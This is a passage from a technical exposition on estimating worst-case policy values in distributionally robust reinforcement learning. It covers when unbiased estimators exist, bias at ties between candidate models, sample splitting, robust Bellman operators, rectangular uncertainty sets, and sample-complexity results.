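The variation between Xie and colleagues' random seeds is more worrying. They trained three policies on the nominal model, changing only the seed, and all three reached between 50.3 and 50.4 months in that model. At $\rho=1$, against an adversary trained for each policy, the policies scored 14.87, 15.97 and 21.53 months. The third policy may be more robust, or its adversary may have missed a weakness that it shares with the others. A policy trained for robustness averaged 25.08 months at $\rho=1$, compared with 17.46 for these three. That ranking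 is credible only if the search works about equally well against both kinds of policy.

A natural check is to train several adversaries from different starting points and keep the one that gives the policy the lowest average value in simulation. This can only improve the search, but it brings back the downward bias seen with a fixed list of models, because the lowest of several simulated averages is low partly by chance. Running the chosen adversary again on fresh simulated patients removes this bias. The new average is an unbiased estimate of the policy's value against that adversary, but that value is still at or above the worst case.

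## When can an estimator be exactly unbiased for the worst-case value?

An estimator that uses a fixed number of observations can be exactly unbiased for the worst-case value only if that value is a polynomial in the probabilities of the nominal model. Contamination sets meet this condition, but most other common sets don't. When two candidates tie for worst, even a large sample does not fully remove the bias.

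### The polynomial condition

Suppose an analyst computes an estimate $T$ from $n$ independent observations. Take two possible nominal models, $P_0$ and $P_1$, and mix them so that each observation comes from $P_1$ with probability $t$ and from $P_0$ otherwise. A biased coin, tossed before each observation, could produce such a sample. The chance that it picks $P_1$ for one particular group of $k$ observations is $t^k(1-t)^{n-k}$. Once the coin has assigned every observation to a model, the average of $T$ is a number that does not depend on $t$. Write $c_k$ for the sum of these numbers over all groups of size $k$. The overall average is then

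$$E_t[T]=\sum_{k=0}^{n}c_k\,t^k(1-t)^{n-k},$$

which is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $n$. If $T$ is unbiased, the worst-case value must equal this polynomial for every $t$ between 0 and 1. The argument requires that every mixture of two possible nominal models is itself possible, that $T$ has a finite average under each of them, and that $n$ is fixed in advance. It does not depend on how the analyst computes $T$, so resampling the data or adding random numbers can't get around it. Multi-level Monte Carlo, which draws a random sample size, can, because the sum may then have infinitely many terms.

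The lecture notes *Sufficiency and Unbiased Estimation* use the same expansion to show that two unbiased estimators must agree if they both ignore the order of the observations. Halmos (1946), in *The Theory of Unbiased Estimation*, proved this uniqueness for the case where the possible models include every discrete distribution. He also showed that the unique estimator has the lowest variance of all unbiased estimators.

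With finitely many possible outcomes, the condition is also sufficient. For $s$ successes in $n$ trials, *Proper losses for discrete generative models* (2022) gives the unbiased estimator of $p^k$,

$$\frac{s(s-1)\cdots(s-k+1)}{n(n-1)\cdots(n-k+1)},$$

which is the share of ordered selections of $k$ different trials that contain only successes. With 8 successes in 10 trials, it estimates $p^2$ as $56/90\approx0.622$, while squaring the success rate gives 0.64. The number of trials must be at least the degree of the polynomial, as *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions* (2017) proves for discrete distributions in general. One trial can't estimate $p^2$, for instance, because the average of any function of a single trial is a straight line in $p$.

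With infinitely many outcomes, the condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the reward can be any number between 0 and 1, and the target is the total probability of the individual rewards that have positive probability. This total is linear along any mixture, yet it has no unbiased estimator. An unbiased estimator would have to equal 1 on every sample, because the target is 1 for every distribution on finitely many rewards. Its average would then also be 1 under the uniform distribution, where the target is 0.

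### Which sets meet the condition

For a policy that succeeds with unknown probability $p$, the worst-case values are as follows.

| Set or penalty | Worst-case value | Does an unbiased estimator exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination, 0.1 | $0.9p$ | Yes |
| Chi-squared penalty, $\lambda=1$ | $p-\tfrac12p(1-p)$ | Yes, from two trials on |
| Total variation, 0.1 | $\max(p-0.1,\,0)$ | Only if $p$ is known to be on one side of 0.1 |
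| Density ratio, $L=2$ | $\max(2p-1,\,p/2)$ | Only if $p$ is known to be on one side of 2/3 |
| Chi-squared, 0.1 | $p-\sqrt{0.1\,p(1-p)}$, or 0 if $p\le1/11$ | Not if $p$ may exceed 1/11 |
| KL, 0.1 | 0 if $p\le0.095$, then a rising curve | Not if $p$ may exceed 0.095 |

For contamination, 0.9 times the success rate is unbiased, even with a single trial. With logged data, 0.9 times the importance-weighted average is also unbiased. Both estimators rely on knowing the lowest possible reward. If the analyst instead uses the lowest reward that can occur under the nominal model, a policy that always succeeds has a worst-case value of 1, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a worst-case value of about 0.899. With a fixed number of trials, an estimator's expected value is a polynomial in the success probability, so it cannot match this jump and the estimator cannot be unbiased. *Bellman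 Unbiasedness* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2025) lists the minimum, the maximum, the median and other quantiles among the quantities that have no unbiased estimator. Cho, Han and colleagues needed unbiased estimates to learn the whole distribution of long-run rewards from sampled next states, and found that moments, such as the average reward and the average squared reward, could be estimated this way.

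An exactly unbiased estimator exists under the chi-squared penalty because the variance is a polynomial of degree two. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes the plug-in estimate's bias. With 8 successes in 10 trials, the plug-in estimate is 0.72 and the unbiased one is 0.711. Limiting the chi-squared divergence to a fixed radius instead puts a square root around the variance, and the result is not a polynomial. If $\sqrt{0.1\,p(1-p)}$ were a polynomial on some interval, its square would be $0.1\,p(1-p)$, so it would have to be a straight line. This is impossible because $p(1-p)$ has two distinct roots and the square of a straight line has only one.

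For the KL set, no polynomial can match the worst-case value for all $p$, because a polynomial that is zero for every $p$ up to 0.095 is zero everywhere. Knowing that $p$ lies in some interval above 0.095 doesn't help. The curve there is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near each point, so a polynomial that matched it on any interval above 0.095 would match it all the way to $p = 1$. But the curve becomes infinitely steep as $p$ approaches 1, which no polynomial does.

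The total variation and density-ratio values consist of two straight lines that meet at a kink. An analyst who knows that $p$ exceeds 0.1 can use the success rate minus 0.1 as an unbiased estimate. This estimate is negative if every trial fails, and rounding it up to zero makes it biased. With ten trials and $p=0.15$, the rounded estimate averages 0.070, but the worst-case value is 0.05. If the analyst is wrong and $p$ is actually 0.05, the unrounded estimate averages $-0.05$ instead of the correct value of 0. *A Bias-Accuracy-Privacy Trilemma for Statistical Estimation* (2023) proves a general version of this for exponential families, which include the binomial and normal distributions. An estimator's average is an analytic function of the family's parameter, so its values on any interval determine it everywhere else.

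Whether an unbiased estimator exists also depends on the range of possible parameters, and *Unbiased Estimation in One-Parameter Exponential Families of the Natural Parameter with Extensions* (2025) studies this dependence for these families. If $p$ can take only $n+1$ different values, an unbiased estimator from $n$ trials exists for any target, because some polynomial of degree at most $n$ passes through any $n+1$ points. But its estimates may be absurd. For example, if $p$ is 0.6, 0.8 or 1 and the target is the KL worst-case value, the only unbiased estimator from two trials gives 1 after two successes, about $-0.20$ after one success and 0.71 after two failures.

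A target may have no unbiased estimator and still be easy to estimate. With ten trials and $p=0.8$, the plug-in estimate for the total variation set is too high by only about $10^{-8}$ on average. Exact unbiasedness is impossible there because of how the target behaves near $p=0.1$, far from the true value. For the density-ratio set, the bias at $p=0.8$ is 0.018 with ten trials and below 0.0001 with a hundred. At the kink, $p=2/3$, the bias is still 0.028 with a hundred trials and shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$.

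### Two candidates that tie for worst

When the candidate models form a fixed list, the worst-case value has a kink wherever two of them tie for the lowest value. Hirano and Porter (2012), in *Impossibility results for nondifferentiable functionals*, prove that with this kind of kink, no estimator can satisfy even a weaker form of unbiasedness that applies only in large samples.

Suppose the policy's value is 0.70 under one candidate and $0.70+h/\sqrt n$ under the other. As the sample size $n$ grows, the gap shrinks as fast as the standard error, so a larger sample doesn't make it easier to tell which candidate is worse. An estimator is locally asymptotically unbiased if, for every $h$, its error multiplied by $\sqrt n$ converges to a distribution with mean zero. If the gap stayed fixed, the minimum of the two estimates would eventually be almost unbiased, but the sample size required depends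 on the gap, which the analyst doesn't know.

The proof reduces the problem to one normal observation. Hirano and Porter (2009) set it out in full in a working paper with the same title. Suppose the analyst knows the first candidate's value exactly. In large samples, the data are then about as informative as a single observation $Z$, normal with mean $h$ and a known variance. The target, measured from 0.70 and multiplied by $\sqrt n$, is $\min(0,h)$. Any estimator is a function $T(Z)$, and its average weights the values of $T$ by a bell curve centred on $h$. Moving the centre slightly changes the weights smoothly, so the average is a smooth function of $h$. The target has slope 1 for negative $h$ and slope 0 for positive $h$, so no smooth function can match it on both sides of zero. Hirano and Porter extended an argument that Blumenthal and Cohen made in 1968 for the minimum of two independent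 normal means.

One remedy is to estimate the bias and subtract it. In the earlier example of two equally good candidates, with independent normal errors and a standard error of 0.05, the minimum was too low by 0.028 on average. The analyst could always add 0.028, or could put the observed gap into the formula for the bias and add the result. The table gives the remaining bias for each method.

| True gap | Plain minimum | Adding 0.028 | Adding the estimated bias |
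|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.028 | 0.000 | −0.017 |
| 0.05 | −0.010 | +0.018 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 | −0.003 | +0.026 | +0.003 |
| 0.2 | 0.000 | +0.028 | +0.001 |

At a true tie, the observed gap averages 0.056, so the analyst underestimates the bias. At a true gap of 0.1, the observed gap is sometimes close to zero, and the correction is then much too large. With a hundred times as many observations, the same pattern appears at a tenth of the scale. A different correction would change where the errors occur, but the corrected estimate would still be a function of the data, so its average would still be smooth. Hirano and Porter note that this also applies to the bootstrap and to methods that first discard some candidates.

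Doss and Sethuraman showed in 1989 that if no unbiased estimator exists, any sequence of estimators whose bias vanishes at every parameter value must have a variance that grows without limit at every parameter value. For example, suppose $Z$ has variance 1 and the analyst approximates the kinked target with polynomials in $h$ of ever higher degree. Each power of $h$ has an unbiased estimator, but the variance of that estimator rises quickly with the power. At $h=0$, the estimator for $h^4$, which is $Z^4-6Z^2+3$, has a variance of 24, and the estimator for $h^{10}$ has a variance of about 3.6 million.

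Economists face the same problem when several inequalities limit one unknown. In an auction, for example, bids give several upper limits on the share of bidders who value the item below a given price. The lowest limit is the most informative, but the lowest of the estimated limits is too low on average. Hirano and Porter report that Haile and Tamer found this bias can be severe at realistic sample sizes and suggested a way to reduce it. The theorem shows that this method can't remove the bias entirely.

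The worst-case value can be estimated accurately even when no unbiased estimator exists. At a tie, the plain minimum has a bias of $-0.028$ and a standard deviation of 0.041, so its root mean squared error is 0.05, the same as for an unbiased estimate of a single candidate that the analyst knows to be the worst. Hirano and Porter suggest local asymptotic minimaxity as an alternative criterion. With squared error, this criterion compares estimators by their largest mean squared error over nearby models.

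Takatsu and Kuchibhotla (2024), in *Generalized van Trees inequality*, work out how small that largest error can be without requiring a smooth target. They replace the target with a smooth approximation, take the unavoidable root mean squared error in estimating the approximation, and subtract the root mean squared difference between the two targets. No estimator can have a smaller worst-case root mean squared error than the result. Rounding off the kink too much weakens this bound, so they look for the approximation that gives the highest bound.

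### Splitting the sample

Another approach uses one half of the data to pick the candidate that looks worst and the other half to estimate its value. The second half has no influence on the choice, so its estimate is unbiased for the chosen candidate. If the first half picks candidate $j$ with probability $q_j$, the final estimate averages

$$\sum_jq_jV_j\;\ge\;\min_jV_j .$$

Splitting therefore replaces the downward bias of the plain minimum with an upward one. With the two candidates above, the bias is exactly zero at a tie, because it doesn't matter which one the first half picks. At a gap of 0.05, the first half picks the higher-value candidate 31% of the time, and the estimate is too high by 0.015. The bias peaks at about 0.017 and falls to 0.005 at a gap of 0.2. The estimate is also noisier because it uses only half the data, with a standard deviation of 0.071 at a tie. Swapping the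 two halves and averaging the results reduces this to 0.057 and leaves the bias unchanged.

For a ball around an estimated model, the analyst can split the data in a similar way, but the bias is then downward instead of upward. For f-divergence sets, the analyst can use the first half of the data to choose the pair of multipliers and the second half to compute the average for that pair. Since no pair has an expected value above the worst-case value, the estimate can't exceed the worst-case value on average.

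Sample splitting also works for the density-ratio set with $L=2$, where $2p-1$ and $p/2$ are both lower bounds and the worst-case value is the larger of the two. If $p=0.7$, they are 0.40 and 0.35. With 50 trials in each half, using the first half to choose between the bounds selects the smaller one 32% of the time, and the estimate averages 0.384. The plug-in estimate from all 100 trials averages 0.409. Splitting has the larger average error here, but it is cautious because it underestimates the worst-case value. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors from the second half's average gives a lower bound that holds in at least 95% of large samples, whether or not $p$ is near the kink.

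### Guarantees on one side

Someone who needs a guarantee may not need an unbiased estimate. Hirano and Porter suggest one-sided quantile unbiasedness, which only asks that the estimate be on the safe side with at least a given probability. For a fixed list this is easy to achieve from below. Let $\hat V_j$ be the estimate for candidate $j$ and $\sigma_j$ its standard error, and report

$$\min_j\,(\hat V_j-1.645\,\sigma_j).$$

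This number is never higher than the same expression for the truly worst candidate. With normal errors, that expression is below the candidate's true value in 95% of samples, so the reported number is below the worst-case value at least that often. This holds for any number of candidates and any pattern of ties, even if the errors are correlated, but the bound is too conservative at ties. With two tied candidates and independent errors, it holds in 99.75% of samples. Leaving out the subtraction gives the plain minimum, which by the same reasoning is at or below the worst-case value in at least half of samples.

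Requiring an estimate to be too high with probability exactly one half for every nearby model is a stronger demand. Hirano and Porter show that no estimator can meet it when two candidates are nearly tied, even in large samples. Median-unbiasedness is easier to achieve when $p$ is the only unknown. Because the density-ratio worst case always rises with $p$, an estimate of $p$ that is too high half the time and too low half the time gives an estimate of the worst case with the same property, even at the kink. Birnbaum points out that replacing negative estimates of a positive quantity with zero also preserves median-unbiasedness, although it makes the estimates biased in the mean, as in the example with ten trials and $p=0.15$.

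### When the worst case is unique and smooth

If one candidate is clearly the worst, or if the worst-case value varies smoothly with the nominal model, ordinary estimates have negligible bias in large samples. Their bias shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$, while their noise shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$.

Smoothness also lets the analyst cancel most of the bias. With two trials, the analyst can double the plug-in estimate based on both and subtract the average of the two single-trial estimates. This would remove the bias entirely if it were exactly proportional to $1/n$. For the 0.8 policy and the KL set of radius 0.1, it lowers the average estimate from 0.730 to 0.659, closer to the true value of 0.605. Some bias remains at any fixed sample size because the KL worst case is not a polynomial.

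Using a ball of candidate models instead of a list doesn't guarantee that the worst-case value is smooth. *Welfare at Risk* (Lambros and Melo, 2025) studies how a policy affects the people who gain least from it when only each group's average effect is known. It bounds the average effect on the worst-off share of individuals by the average effect on the worst-off share when people are ranked by their group's average effect. It then lets the mix of groups vary within an f-divergence ball and finds the lowest bound by maximising a concave function of a few variables.

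Suppose the policy raises success by 0.1 for older people and 0.3 for younger people, and the analyst wants this bound for the worst-off half. If a share $s$ of the population is older, the bound is 0.1 when $s$ is at least one half and $0.3-0.4s$ otherwise. The bound has a kink at $s=0.5$, where a plug-in estimate from 100 people is too high by about 0.008 on average. A chi-squared ball of radius 0.1 lets the adversary increase the share of older people by $\sqrt{0.1\,s(1-s)}$. The worst-case bound is then 0.1 for every $s$ above about 0.35, so the bias at $s=0.5$ almost disappears. But the kink moves to about $s=0.35$, and the estimate there has a bias of about 0.008.

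## What changes when the policy acts over many steps?

When a policy acts repeatedly, each action affects both the immediate reward and the situations the policy will face later. Small worst-case losses and estimation errors can then add up.

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has states, actions, rewards and a transition probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward earned $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the value of a policy that starts in state $s$ is

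$$v(s)=E\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Bigr].$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, no value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma=0.99$. For a policy that looks only at the current state, the value also satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits it into the next reward and everything after that:

$$v(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Bigl[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Bigr].$$

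Suppose a firm earns 1 from a subscriber every month, and its policy keeps a subscriber for the next month with probability 0.8. Customers who leave never return, so their value is 0. With $\gamma=0.9$, the value of a subscriber satisfies $v=1+0.9\times0.8\,v$, which gives $v\approx3.57$.

### The robust Bellman operator

The robust Bellman operator $T$ replaces the expected future value with its worst case. If $\mathcal U_s$ contains the transition distributions that the candidate models allow in state $s$, then

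$$(Tv)(s)=\min_{P_s\in\mathcal U_s}\;\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Bigl[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_s(s'\mid a)\,v(s')\Bigr].$$

This is the single-decision problem with the value of the next state added to the reward, so the same formulas solve it. For a KL set of radius 0.1 around the subscriber's transition probabilities, the lowest chance of staying is 0.605. The worst-case value satisfies $v=1+0.9\times0.605\,v$, so it is about 2.20. This is 38% below the nominal value, a larger drop than the 24% fall in the monthly chance of staying from 0.8, because the lower chance applies every month.

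With many states, the analyst can't solve one equation at a time, because each state's value depends on the others. The usual method starts with a guess, such as 0 everywhere, and applies $T$ repeatedly. In the example this gives 1, 1.54, 1.84, 2.00 and so on, approaching 2.20.

The method always converges because $T$ is a contraction. Suppose two guesses $u$ and $v$ differ by at most $d$ in every state. The distribution that minimises the expression for $v$ in state $s$ is also available for $u$, and using it there changes the result by at most $\gamma d$. Hence $(Tu)(s)\le(Tv)(s)+\gamma d$, and the same holds with $u$ and $v$ swapped. Each application of $T$ therefore multiplies the largest difference by at most $\gamma$, so exactly one function satisfies $Tv=v$, and repeated application converges to it from any starting guess. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, a guess of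 0 is off by at most 100, and 917 applications bring the error below 0.01.

### Rectangular sets

The limit of these applications, $v^*$, is the policy's worst-case value if the set is rectangular, meaning that it contains every combination of the transition distributions its models allow in separate states. The distributions that attain the minimum in each state then form a single candidate model, and $v^*$ is the policy's value under that model. No other candidate $P$ gives a lower value, because applying $T$ repeatedly to the value under $P$ converges to $v^*$ without ever raising it. The first application can't raise it because $T$ minimises over a set that includes $P$, and further applications can't raise it either.

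*Robust Markov Decision Processes* treats the calculation as a second MDP, in which each action is the adversary's choice of a transition distribution. Standard MDP algorithms can then find the worst model.

Assuming rectangularity can make the worst-case estimate too low. For example, suppose a task requires two successes in a row and has no discounting. The success probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5 under model 1, and 0.5 and 0.9 under model 2, so the value is $0.9\times0.5=0.45$ under both. The recursion takes the lowest probability at the second stage and then at the first. Both are 0.5, so the result is $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, which is lower than the value under either model.

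The recursion takes much less computation than checking every combination. With 20 stages and two possible probabilities at each, it uses 40 numbers instead of about a million combinations. But the bound can be very loose. If the task has ten stages and the two models alternate between 0.9 and 0.5 in opposite order, each model gives a value of about 0.018, while the rectangular bound is about 0.001.

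The bound is exact when the same model is worst in every state. If model 1 gave 0.5 at both stages and model 2 gave 0.9 at both, the bound would again be 0.25, but model 1 would attain it. The looseness comes from models that are bad in one state and good in another. Even then, 0.25 is the correct worst-case value if conditions can change between the stages, so that model 2 describes the first and model 1 the second.

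An intermediate assumption, called the "Lightning Does Not Strike Twice" model, lets the environment depart from the nominal model only a limited number of times. Suppose a task requires success at three stages, each with a nominal success probability of 0.8, and at most one of these probabilities can drop to 0.6. The worst-case value is $0.8\times0.8\times0.6=0.384$, compared with 0.512 under the nominal model and 0.216 if all three can drop. The recursion still works if the state includes the number of departures so far.

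Sets can also differ in how they treat the actions within a state. In an $(s,a)$-rectangular set, the adversary chooses a separate distribution for each state and action, while in an $s$-rectangular set it may have to choose the distributions for all the actions in a state together. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) credits the first kind to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui. Li, Wang and Si (2025) argue in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* that $(s,a)$-rectangular sets are unrealistic for managing stock, because customers' demand should not depend on how much the shop has just ordered.

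For example, suppose a shop tosses a fair coin to decide between a large order and none. A large order pays 1 if demand is high, no order pays 1 if demand is low, and otherwise the shop earns nothing. If the chance of high demand can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7 but is the same for both choices, the expected reward is always 0.5. If the adversary may pick a different chance for each choice, the worst case is 0.3. The two sets give the same worst case for a policy that never randomises, because only one action matters in each state.

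The set that Li and colleagues go on to analyse allows demand to differ from one order to another. It limits only the total divergence over all the actions in a state, to the radius times the number of actions. If the policy never randomises, the adversary can apply this whole total to the one action the policy takes. With two actions and a KL radius of 0.1, the lowest chance of an event with nominal probability 0.8 is then about 0.517 instead of 0.605.

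### Sets that are not rectangular

Rectangularity is unnecessary for a short list of models that the analyst can check one by one. The problem is difficult when the set is infinite and a choice in one state limits the choices in others. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) cites a theorem that evaluating a fixed policy over such a set is strongly NP-hard, even if the set is a convex polyhedron. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute the worst-case value to within $\varepsilon$ in time polynomial in the size of the problem and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) notes that this is true even with finitely many states.

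*Robust Markov Decision Processes* adapts a proof that starts from a well-known NP-hard problem, which is to decide whether $n$ towns connected by one-way roads have a round trip that visits every town exactly once. To turn this into policy evaluation, let the towns be states with one action each. The process starts in a chosen home town and earns a reward of 1 whenever it is there. A candidate model assigns probabilities to the roads out of each town, and the probabilities on the roads into each town must also add up to one. This second condition links the states, because raising the probability of reaching a town from one neighbor lowers the total left for its other neighbors.

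The adversary tries to keep the process away from home for as long as possible. The condition on incoming roads limits the average time between visits to $n$ steps. Since $\gamma^t$ is a convex function of $t$, the adversary does best if every return takes exactly $n$ steps, which gives a value of $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. This is possible only if the round trip exists. With five towns and $\gamma=0.9$, the worst-case value is about 2.44 if it does and higher if it doesn't, so a fast way to compute worst-case values would also be a fast way to solve the puzzle.

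Evaluation is still easy for some linked sets. In one class, every transition distribution is a fixed mixture of a few shared distributions, and the adversary chooses each shared distribution independently. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, the adversary wants each shared distribution to lead to states with low future value, whatever the current state. The same choice is therefore worst from every state, so ignoring the links doesn't change the worst-case value. If the reward also depends on the next state, moving to the same place may earn a high reward from one state and a low reward from another. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows that evaluation is then NP-hard, even with a single shared distribution.

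*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies sets with a single global constraint and points out that a known hardness proof needs many linear constraints at once. For general sets, *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* aims to find the exact worst case, but *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) describes such methods as computationally demanding. Efficient evaluation also matters when searching for a policy, because recent gradient methods use evaluation as a subroutine, as *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes.

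When a few parameters link the states, dividing their range into small regions can tighten the rectangular bound. Suppose the success probabilities in the two-stage task are $0.5+0.4\theta$ and $0.9-0.4\theta$, for $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The lowest value is 0.45, at either end of the range, but minimizing each stage separately gives a bound of 0.25. Splitting the range into ten equal parts, minimizing each stage separately within each part and taking the lowest result raises the bound to $0.5\times0.86=0.43$. Song and Marrero divide the range of shared parameters in this way to bound the loss from their treatment recommendations. The computation grows quickly with the number of parameters, since splitting each of ten parameters into ten parts gives ten billion regions.

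An analyst who can't find the exact worst-case value can still bound it. The rectangular bound is a lower limit, and the policy's value under any candidate model is an upper limit. In the two-stage task, these limits are 0.25 and 0.45.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an estimate of the robust Bellman operator is too high by $b$ on average in every state. Adding a constant $c$ to all future values raises the operator's output by $\gamma c$, so repeated application settles at a value that is too high by an amount satisfying $c=b+\gamma c$. The solution is

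$$c=\frac{b}{1-\gamma}.$$

A bias of 0.001 in the operator therefore becomes 0.1 in the value when $\gamma=0.99$. If the bias differs between states, the error is at most the largest one-step bias divided by $1-\gamma$.

The one-step bias also grows with the differences between future values. For the KL set of radius 0.1, the plug-in estimate from 100 observations is too high by 0.0014 when the two outcomes are worth 0 and 1. If the outcomes are next states whose values differ by 10, the bias is 0.014 before discounting. Over a long horizon, it can add up to about 1.4.

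Using the same data at every step adds another bias. Suppose the firm has watched 100 subscribers for one month and computes the worst-case value of a subscriber from the observed share who stayed. The estimate is about 0.03 too high on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.23. Only about 0.006 of the bias comes from overestimating the worst-case chance of staying, $q$. The rest comes from the convexity of the value, $1/(1-0.9q)$, in $q$. Multi-level Monte Carlo can provide unbiased estimates of the operator, but most of the bias would remain if the firm used one such estimate at every step.

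This second effect also occurs in ordinary evaluation. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, derived approximations for the bias and variance of a fixed policy's ordinary value when an analyst computes it from estimated rewards and transition probabilities. For $m$ states, write the rewards and values as vectors and the policy's transition probabilities as an $m\times m$ matrix $P$. The Bellman equation then gives

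$$v=(I-\gamma P)^{-1}r=Xr .$$

Each entry of $X$ is the expected discounted number of visits to one state when starting from another. The value is linear in the rewards, so unbiased errors in the rewards alone cause no bias. It is not linear in $P$, and the bias is approximately

$$\gamma^2XQv+\gamma XB .$$

Here $Q$ combines the sampling covariances of the estimated transition probabilities with $X$, and $B$ reflects the correlation between errors in the rewards and in the transitions. The covariance matrix of the estimated values is approximately $XWX^{\top}$, where $W$ is a diagonal matrix containing the sampling variance of the one-step estimate in each state. The true parameters are unknown, so the analyst has to use estimates in these formulas.

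For the subscriber, the monthly reward is known, so $B$ is zero. The staying probability is 0.8, and its estimate from 100 customers has a variance of 0.0016. The bias formula gives

$$\frac{\gamma^2\times0.0016}{(1-0.8\gamma)^3},$$

or 0.059 when $\gamma=0.9$. The true value is 3.57, and the standard deviation of the estimate is just under 0.5. As with a single decision, the bias shrinks like $1/n$ and the standard deviation like $1/\sqrt n$, but $n$ is now the number of records for the least-sampled state and action that the policy uses.

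Mannor and colleagues tested the formulas on a clothing catalogue's records of 1.72 million customers. They sorted customers into 64 states by time since last purchase, number of items bought and average price. They estimated the value of the firm's existing mailing policy from separate parts of the data and compared the results with the estimate from all the data. With about 1.6 million observations in each part, the average size of the bias was 0.12% of the value at $\gamma=0.5$, 0.42% at 0.98 and 2.38% at 0.996. The standard deviation was 3.57% at $\gamma=0.5$ and 5.26% at 0.996, so random error was larger than bias throughout.

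Mannor and colleagues also checked how often the true value lay within two estimated standard deviations. With about 657,000 observations per part, this happened 95.4% of the time at $\gamma=0.5$ but 92.2% at $\gamma=0.996$. They attribute the drop to the terms their approximation leaves out, which matter more over long horizons.

The bias was much larger when they used the same data to choose a policy and to evaluate it. At $\gamma=0.98$, with about 1.6 million observations, the chosen policy's estimated value was too high by around 6.3% of the true optimal value. They recommend evaluating a chosen policy on a separate sample.

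These experiments concern the ordinary value. A similar expansion could work for the worst-case value where it varies smoothly with the estimated probabilities, but not at a kink where two models tie for worst.

### How the data requirement depends on the set

In *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) asked whether robustness requires more data. They assumed a simulator that can draw next states for any state and action, and counted the samples needed to find a policy whose worst-case value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable. They used $(s,a)$-rectangular sets and a plug-in method that applies the robust Bellman equation to estimated transition probabilities. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the numbers of samples required, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, are as follows.

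| Problem | Samples needed | Relative to the ordinary problem at $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value | $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ | 1 |
| Total variation, radius $\delta\ge1-\gamma$ | $SA/((1-\gamma)^2\delta\,\varepsilon^2)$ | 0.1 for $\delta=0.1$ |
| Chi-squared, radius near 1 | $SA/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ | 100 |

With total variation, the robust problem never needs more data than the ordinary one, and for radii below $1-\gamma$ it needs the same amount. One reason is that the adversary can send a share $\delta$ of the probability to the worst state at every step. This limits how much the starting state matters, and smaller differences between future values mean smaller errors at each step. If $d$ is the difference in worst-case value between the best and worst states, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then $d\le1+\gamma(1-\delta)d$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.1$,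 $d$ is at most about 9.2, while in the ordinary problem it can be as large as 100.

Chi-squared sets can need more data because their worst case is sensitive to rare transitions. Suppose a move to a disastrous state has a nominal probability of 0.0001. At a chi-squared radius of 1, the adversary can raise it to 0.0101. If the nominal probability were 0.0002, the adversary could raise it to 0.0143, so the analyst needs enough data to tell the two nominal probabilities apart. At a total variation radius of 0.1, the adversary could raise them to 0.1001 and 0.1002, so the difference hardly matters. Shi and colleagues' lower bound for chi-squared also keeps growing as the radius increases past about $1/(1-\gamma)$.

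Li and colleagues studied $s$-rectangular sets based on KL and related divergences, with rewards that may depend on the next state. The best earlier bound for KL grew with $S^2A^2$, and theirs grows with $SA$. For 100 states and 10 actions, this factor falls from a million to a thousand. The earlier bound also became infinite as the radius approached zero, while the new one holds for every positive radius. It is of order

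$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\,p_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $p_{\min}$ is again the smallest positive transition probability. The formula is only an upper bound, so it does not prove that $s$-rectangular sets need more data than the ordinary problem.

Both studies are about finding a good policy, so their formulas are more useful for comparing sets of candidate models than for deciding how many records an evaluation needs.

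They also assume that the simulator can start from any state. A learner that can only reach states by acting in the training environment may almost never see the states that matter after the environment changes. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, measure this mismatch with a "supremal visitation ratio" between the training and deployment environments. They prove that learning can become exponentially hard if the ratio is unbounded.

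A modest change at each step can produce a very large ratio between how often the policy reaches a state after deployment and how often it did in training. Suppose a state is reachable only through 20 successful moves in a row, each with probability 0.5 in training. About one attempt in a million reaches it. If the probability of each move rises to 0.9 after deployment, about 12% of attempts reach it. Each move is 1.8 times as likely as in training, so visits to the final state are more than 127,000 times as frequent.

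## How does a random sample size remove the bias, and at what cost?

Using a random number of observations can remove the bias that estimators with a fixed number have for most worst-case values. Multi-level Monte Carlo usually draws a small sample and occasionally a very large one, and it weights the corrections from large samples so that the biases cancel on average. This makes the estimates noisier, and the analyst must be able to draw however many new observations the method requires.

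Jacob and Thiery (2015), in *On nonnegative unbiased estimators*, trace early versions of the idea in physics to an unpublished scheme by John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam. In 2015, Jose Blanchet and Peter Glynn worked out the form that robust evaluation uses.

### The construction

For example, the worst-case value is 0.605 for the policy that succeeds with probability 0.8 and the KL set of radius 0.1. Estimating it once takes four steps.

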